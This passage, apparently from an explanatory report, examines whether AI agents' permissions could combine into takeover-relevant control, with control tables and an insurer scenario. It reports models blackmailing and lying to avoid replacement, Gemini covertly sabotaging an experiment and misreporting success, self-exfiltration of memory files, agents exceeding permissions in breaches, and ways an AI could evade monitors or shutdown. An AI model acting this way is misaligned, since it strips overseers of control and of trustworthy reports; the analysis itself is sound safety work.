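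Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic also says that its models stuck to their exercises in these incidents, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 made an effort to hide its actions.

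### Experiments on goals of a model's own

Evidence that models act for goals of their own comes mostly from simulations. In the best known, the agentic misalignment experiments published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email and internal information as agents in fictional companies.

Willison describes an earlier test of Claude Opus 4 that led to the experiments. The model read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that in the later experiments, models from different developers also helped with corporate espionage and lied to avoid being shut down, though they normally refused harmful requests. The models used information their simulated employers had let them read.

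Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. In the technical version of that post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a related scenario much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model was treating the scenario as the start of a drama and behaving as AIs do in science fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any examples of an agent using tools.

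Critics say that experiments like these use toy settings, push models toward unethical choices, and may show models playing the part of an evil AI rather than how they would act in real use. Anthropic itself said it deliberately limited the models' options. The 96 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail a real employer. But the role-playing explanation is only partly reassuring, because a real company's emails could also prompt a model to play that part, and a threat does the same harm whether or not the model is role-playing.

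Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of that improvement may be limited to scenarios like the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

Training later models to reason about ethical problems seems to have worked better than training them on the test. In one experiment, examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also explained the model's values reduced it to 3 percent. Anthropic says its audits still can't rule out a Claude model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative.

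A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an agent doing research inside an AI company had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent, and managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it noticed that the training program would load any file with the right name from a temporary folder, which the agent could already access as part of its job. It put a file of zeros there, which made the experiment do nothing, and then reported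 that the run had succeeded.

Eleven other models went through the same scenario, and only one interfered covertly, in a single run. Most sometimes halted or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team. These differences don't reliably rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario by looking for failures in particular models. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, although it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

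In another experiment, models had to label whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time when the instructions said that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train the refusal out of future models. This rate was 17 percent when the instructions said that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead. When the model was explicitly allowed to decline the task, it mostly did, but it still gave the wrong label in 4 percent of cases.

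An AI reviewer could do this with no access beyond the right to give a verdict. Here the model acted to protect a refusal it thought was right, a goal of its own but not a wish for power.

Gemini came closer to seeking lasting independence in a simulation where its operator told it to shut down. It copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove them, it removed the visible request for copies but secretly made another backup.

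### Is there a case of an agent seeking power?

No public case outside a simulation shows an agent pursuing power over a long period. The agents in AISI's exercise were trying to solve it, and the matplotlib agent wanted its code accepted. ROME obtained computing power and a way around a network control, but there is no sign that the two were part of one plan. METR's evidence on motive also pointed mostly to agents trying to finish tasks.

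The most patient agents may be missing from the record, as with human spies, but the agents people have caught weren't good at hiding. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, and the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any of them. An agent of that generation with a long-running secret plan would probably have left traces for anyone who looked. Newer models may be better at concealment.

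Motive also makes a measurable difference in simulations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful objective unnoticed. Models with similar capabilities could differ a good deal in risk. The monitor in these simulations was GPT-4.1, a much older model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about a well-defended company.

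People disagree about what this means for access. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and blames most of the risk on permissions broader than the task requires. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of the summer's testing incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who equip agents to do harm. If this view is right, narrower permissions and better-designed tests would remove most of the danger, and the incidents have little to do with takeover.

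Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, is more worried by the same incidents. He points out that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful, and that companies with billions of dollars at stake haven't managed to train this out of them. An agent that treats controls as obstacles could start seeking more computing power, more credentials and fewer interruptions even if it doesn't want power for its own sake, because these would help with almost any difficult task.

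Both views support giving agents less access, but they differ on whether that would be enough. The cases where agents rewrote their own permissions or borrowed another agent's account favour Hobbhahn's view, because those agents already had narrow access and worked around the limits.

An overreaching agent has little reason to keep extra access after its task ends, but some tasks, such as keeping a network secure, never end. An agent with such a task always has a use for its access, so it might resist losing that access, as the security AI does in Kalra and Boudreaux's scenario.

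## Whether many limited permissions can add up to takeover-relevant control

An agent that resists losing its access gains little control if that access covers only one website or one mailbox. Most agents hold narrow rights like these. A takeover would require combining them, either through several agents acting together or through one agent making use of the others.

There are good reasons to think that many limited permissions could add up to takeover-relevant control. Permission to write code, permission to release it and permission to close security alerts each allow limited harm alone, but an AI that can use all three can change a company's live systems without the security team finding out. Chains of agents and forgotten access keys often link such permissions even when no single account holds them all. Some agents also run the company's defences. And when a company divides a sensitive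 job between two agents, both may run on the same model.

On the other hand, most agents work for ordinary firms, and all the permissions at a thousand such firms combined might not cover a single power station, army or set of model weights. People also keep backups that agents can't reach, hold the keys to the server rooms and can switch the machines off by hand. An AI could do enormous damage before people switched the machines off and still control nothing afterwards.

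In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval. This is more reassuring about typical agents than about a takeover, which would depend on the agents with the most access.

### Do useful agents need broad access?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that agents' access would have to be broad. He started from the different ways companies protect themselves against outsiders and insiders. They guard against outsiders mostly with fixed rules that software enforces. Nothing a Facebook user types into a post will open a stranger's private messages, and no program that a customer runs on a rented AWS server should open another customer's files. These rules don't depend on an employee noticing anything, which matters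 because there are so many users.

Fixed rules can't protect a company from its engineers in the same way, because some engineers need direct access to machines that hold users' data, and others write the code that enforces the rules. Companies therefore have engineers review each other's code and require several people to approve dangerous commands. This takes a lot of human work, but there are far fewer engineers than users. An engineer also can't keep testing the safeguards, since getting caught could mean dismissal or arrest.

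Shlegeris had the impression that security staff at AI companies planned to treat AI workers like outsiders and confine them to small, locked-down systems. He guessed that this wouldn't last, because an AI doing an engineer's job would need an engineer's access. The company would then have too many AI workers for people to check, with access too broad for fixed rules. He was unsure about this, and he thought companies had enough advantages over their AI workers to make the problem worth working on.

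Several people replied that he had underestimated ordinary security practice. One thought a company could get at least 80 percent of the benefit by giving the AI no more than 20 percent of the access, with a person deciding whether to grant more when the AI asked. Another pointed out that most software companies don't give human developers full control of the live servers, even though they would work faster with it. Someone with a background in IT administration explained that large companies ideally keep administrators out of the systems that record their actions and grant access. An AI company could likewise separate the hardware that runs a model from the tools the model uses, and investigate any unexpected connection between them as it would an intrusion.

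Part of the disagreement is about what kind of agent the work requires. If short-lived agents can each do a small piece of a job, narrow access barely reduces their usefulness, but if the job needs one agent that remembers a whole project for months, dividing its access could remove most of its value. Another commenter noted that dividing roles works well among people partly because they have different interests and would find it hard to conspire, which may not be true of several copies of one model.

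In 2026, some agents have narrow permissions and others have broad ones. GitHub's cloud agent can change only one branch of one repository, and AWS's operations agent gets a temporary credential for each approved change, so vendors can evidently sell useful agents with narrow permissions. At AI companies, the setting Shlegeris had in mind, agents could generally use the tools of the employee they worked for.

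The proposal to start agents with little access and have them ask for more looks weaker because users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12 percent of the time it did so to request missing credentials or access. An agent that starts with narrow access may therefore soon gain more.

Official advice is much stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national agencies co-wrote, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone further than the agencies recommend.

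One of the agencies' own examples supports Shlegeris. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files on its computers so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The company could take that permission away, but installing updates requires extensive access, and it is hard to write a fixed rule that distinguishes necessary changes from harmful ones.

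OpenAI's test agents were outsiders in Shlegeris's sense, with few permissions and fixed rules around them. The rules failed because the software enforcing them had unknown flaws. Narrow access is therefore not enough against a strong hacker, which is a problem for the replies. OpenAI's response combines both styles of security. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is isolating agents more strictly and has software that reads their reasoning and alerts staff. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

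But those agents were much more dangerous than the ones customers use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of exercise. Adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold.

### What each setting supplies

The table below compares the six takeover requirements across four settings. "Granted" means at least some agents in that setting already have permissions that meet the requirement, even if only on a small scale. "Reachable" means an agent might meet it by using the permissions it already has, for example through another agent, a forgotten key or a person it misleads. "To seize" means an agent would probably have to break through a control. Each mark describes the best-placed agents in a setting, not typical ones.

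| Requirement | Ordinary company | Cloud or security supplier | AI developer | Government network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned computing power | Granted: some cloud agents can create machines, up to a limit | Reachable: coding tools can run under powerful production roles | Granted: agents could start computing jobs much as their users could | To seize: no known agent there can order machines |
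| Copies of its weights | To seize: the strongest models run elsewhere | To seize: no known agent can read the models a supplier hosts | Reachable: at two developers, a second person must approve | To seize: no known agent can read the models installed there |
| Persistence after discovery | Reachable: an agent's code keeps running after its key stops working | Reachable: updates install themselves on customers' machines | Reachable: an agent may help train the next model | To seize: staff can remove a model, though slowly |
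| Disabling or misleading defenders | Granted: triage agents close alerts without approval | Granted: triage products close alerts for many customers | Reachable: a researcher posing as a misaligned model fooled the monitors | Reachable: the Army is putting supervised agents on its network |
| Control of essential systems | To seize: language models mostly stay out of industrial controls | Reachable: a bad update can stop hospitals' computers, but not run them | To seize: agents help with research, not public services | Reachable: the Army's network is itself essential |
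| Influence over people or force | Reachable: some agents read employees' email | Reachable: suppliers hold many customers' private data | Reachable: staff rely on agents' research results | Reachable: AI ranks targets, but a person gives the order |

Only four of the 24 marks are "granted", and they cover two requirements, computing power and misleading defenders. An AI developer comes closest to supplying what a takeover needs because the weights and the hardware to run them are in one place. But an agent there would still lack control of essential systems and would have to reach another organisation to get it.

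Some marks rest on better evidence than others. The marks for computing power and persistence at developers draw on METR's assessment, which found that small rogue deployments were plausible but that ones able to survive a determined shutdown were not. July's events are some evidence that weights are hard to take, even for agents that have far exceeded their permissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Yet OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that no agents left the company's network. However, the agents may never have tried to leave, since they were trying to pass a test.

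The mark for persistence at suppliers depends on an agent getting a harmful change into an update. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which supplies models and data to many developers, found no unauthorised software change that had shipped. That doesn't prove the agents lacked the permissions to make one.

The government column is the least certain, because departments don't publish what agents on secret networks are allowed to do. The six cyber agencies say agents work in defence and critical infrastructure, but not what they control. If some of those agents can already operate equipment, at least one of the marks for essential systems is too low.

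### Four agents in one company

Consider an insurance company that divides its sensitive IT work among four agents.

| Agent | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Propose changes to the company's software | Approve or release them |
| Build agent | Check proposed changes and release those that pass | Write or edit code |
| Monitoring agent | Read logs and close alerts it judges to be false | Alter the logs or any other system |
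| Identity-desk agent | Grant and withdraw access when staff or other agents ask | Change its own access |

A misaligned coding agent that tried to get lasting access to customers' records would need help from all three other agents. The build agent would have to release a harmful change, the monitoring agent would have to dismiss the resulting alert, and the identity-desk agent would have to approve an account the coding agent could keep using. If those three agents are reliable and independent, any one of them could stop the attempt by refusing.

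Now suppose all four agents run on the same model. The limits that software enforces still hold. The coding agent can't release anything itself, and the monitoring agent can't delete a log entry, so a person who reads the logs could still find out what happened. But where a limit relies on one agent's judgement of another, it may fail. The build agent might approve the change, and the monitoring agent might close the alert, for the same reason the coding agent wrote the harmful code.

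The identity-desk agent matters most because it can remove the other limits. The coding agent cannot release code unless the identity-desk agent gives it permission, so that restriction depends on an agent's judgement. The company could fix this by requiring a person to approve any change to an agent's permissions. This check would protect several of the other limits. The person would also be more likely to read each request, because permission changes would come up less often than requests to approve individual commands.

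Most of the separations the six agencies recommend would still work if all the agents ran on one model, including logs that agents can't write to and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. But the Australian Signals Directorate also suggests having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and having a person also approve high-risk ones. If those agents share a model, the extra approvals may add little protection.

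In one experiment, copies of the same model tended to make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), models acted as observers and inferred what their teammates were doing, partly in cooperative games. When there was evidence to go on, a single Claude Opus 5.5 observer misread a teammate 11 percent of the time, and all three observers misread the same teammate 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together only 0.15 percent of the time. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 32 percent for one observer and 16 percent for all three. The better model made about a third as many individual mistakes, but the rate at which all three observers were wrong together was lower by less than half.

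Sharing a model can also make routine work more reliable while weakening safeguards. Suppose each of two agents is wrong 20 percent of the time. A job that needs both to be right fails 36 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 20 percent if they always err together. For a safeguard that fails only when both are wrong, the failure rate instead rises from 4 percent to 20 percent. After moving all its agents to one model, the insurer might see fewer failed jobs and conclude that the arrangement was safer, even though its safeguard against a harmful change had become five times as likely to fail.

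These figures concern honest mistakes, but agents can also get into the habit of approving each other's work without proper checks. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents with a history of mutual approval accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the required evidence, while agents without that history accepted 5 of 60. But none of them covered for its partner, and they told an auditor that the evidence had never arrived. Questioning the insurer's agents separately might therefore reveal that their checks had lapsed, though a misaligned model might lie.

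Running one or two of the agents on a different model would help, preferably one from another developer, because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes.

If all the checks failed, the coding agent would have the customers' records, a hidden way back into the insurer's systems and perhaps a few rented machines. That would be a disaster for the insurer, but its staff could still disconnect the network, remove all four agents and restore the systems from a backup, as long as none of the agents had permission to delete that backup.

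### The same agents in a thousand companies

If a thousand companies each have four such agents, all running on the same model, the AI's combined access is far greater, but the agents would have to coordinate to use it for a common purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can affect each other through a shared environment without messaging each other directly. The agents OpenAI was testing did communicate outside their own company. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that they took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there.

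OpenAI's account of the agents gives some idea of how well such cooperation might work. Some looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent messaged it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. A few determined copies might therefore be able to recruit many hesitant ones.

But the agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI gives no example of an agent warning a person. These agents all worked on similar tasks for one organisation, and agents spread across a thousand companies would have less reason to look for each other.

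More companies also means more chances for someone to notice. If each of the thousand companies took 60 days on average to spot something wrong, with the same chance every day and independently of the others, the first would spot it after about an hour and a half on average. But if they all rely on the same model to judge their alerts, their chances aren't independent, and the first discovery could take almost as long as it would at a single company.

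A company that notices a problem also has to understand it. Three days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Outsiders were still working out what the agents had done in July when, on 25 September, researchers published a technical reconstruction that is listed in the AI Incident Database. That week, Hof (2026) reported in *More agents go rogue* a researcher's finding that a swarm of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's, had broken into a government agency. Better monitoring could shorten such delays considerably. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents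 was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

Once people understand what is happening, they have to remove the agents' access. Hugging Face did this two days after the agents entered its production systems. Security companies now sell agent kill switches and tools for undoing agents' actions, but a thousand companies would each have to use them. Most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey weren't very confident they could revoke an agent's access quickly.

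The model's developer could act much faster if the thousand companies use the model through an online service, because it could then stop every copy at once without cancelling any credentials. Accounts and back doors that the agents had created would remain, but would do nothing until another AI or a person used them. An AI with a copy of its weights running elsewhere could return through those back doors, which makes such copies unusually important. Companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers would each have to shut down their own copies, because nobody could stop them all centrally.

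Even an AI that controls copies of itself needs electricity, cooling and working chips, and for now people supply all of these. Technicians can cut the power to a data centre without a password. Parts wear out, and it takes many people to make and deliver new ones. An AI that shut down the power grid would soon stop its own hardware, unless it had backup generators and someone to refuel them. It would therefore need people to keep working for it, willingly or not, or enough robots to replace them. Administrator rights at a thousand firms would not give it either the workers or the robots, though it could use the firms' money and private information to recruit or blackmail people.

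People are slower to switch off infrastructure that they also depend on. Cutting power to enough data centres to stop an unknown number of AI copies could also shut down hospital record systems and payments, so officials would want to be sure before ordering it.

### Damage, disruption and lasting control

An AI can use its permissions to harm one organisation, harm many, or gain control that people can't take back. Stix and colleagues make a similar division. Their mildest category, deviation, covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The two more severe categories are bounded loss of control, which people can eventually contain, and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

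Stix and colleagues describe each scenario by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. But they use the same estimate of economic cost for both, so a very expensive but brief event gets the same persistence score as an equally expensive one that nobody can stop. For a takeover, this difference matters most. An AI that kept control without killing anyone or doing much economic damage would also be hard to place on their scale.

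Local damage is already common. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Overall, 31 percent had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, and in the UK 53 percent had. The survey was commissioned by Dataiku, which sells AI software. A policy breach can be minor, but the PocketOS deletion shows how much a single agent can destroy with one misplaced key.

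Widespread disruption would take more access, though perhaps not much more than some agents can get today. A faulty update from a single supplier caused the CrowdStrike outage, and an agent with permission to release such an update could cause something similar. A model used by many companies could also cause widespread disruption without going through a supplier, if its copies all deleted data on the same day. Recovery might take weeks and people might die, especially if the agents destroyed the backups first. But an AI that did this would reveal itself and lose most of its access.

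Lasting control is harder to achieve than destruction, which has to succeed only once, because control has to survive every attempt to end it. If people tried 20 times to remove an AI, and each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the AI would have only about a 12 percent chance of remaining in control. It could improve those odds by using its control to hinder later attempts, for instance by locking out administrators or misleading investigators. Its position is therefore weakest at the beginning, when people have the most ways to remove it.

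In July's incident, cancelling the agents' credentials wasn't enough, because the agents could find new flaws. OpenAI eventually stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. That worked because the model ran only on hardware that OpenAI controlled.

To resist that last step, an AI would need a copy of its weights and a safe place to run it, and almost no agent has permissions that provide either. Alternatively, people might know about the AI and choose to keep it, as OpenBrain's committee does with Agent-4. Ordinary permissions could contribute to this without any break-in. Each job that a company, hospital or army gives to an agent is one more job that stops when someone switches the agent off. If nobody has kept the skills or spare systems to do those jobs another way, the people in charge may be able to remove the AI but unwilling to do so.
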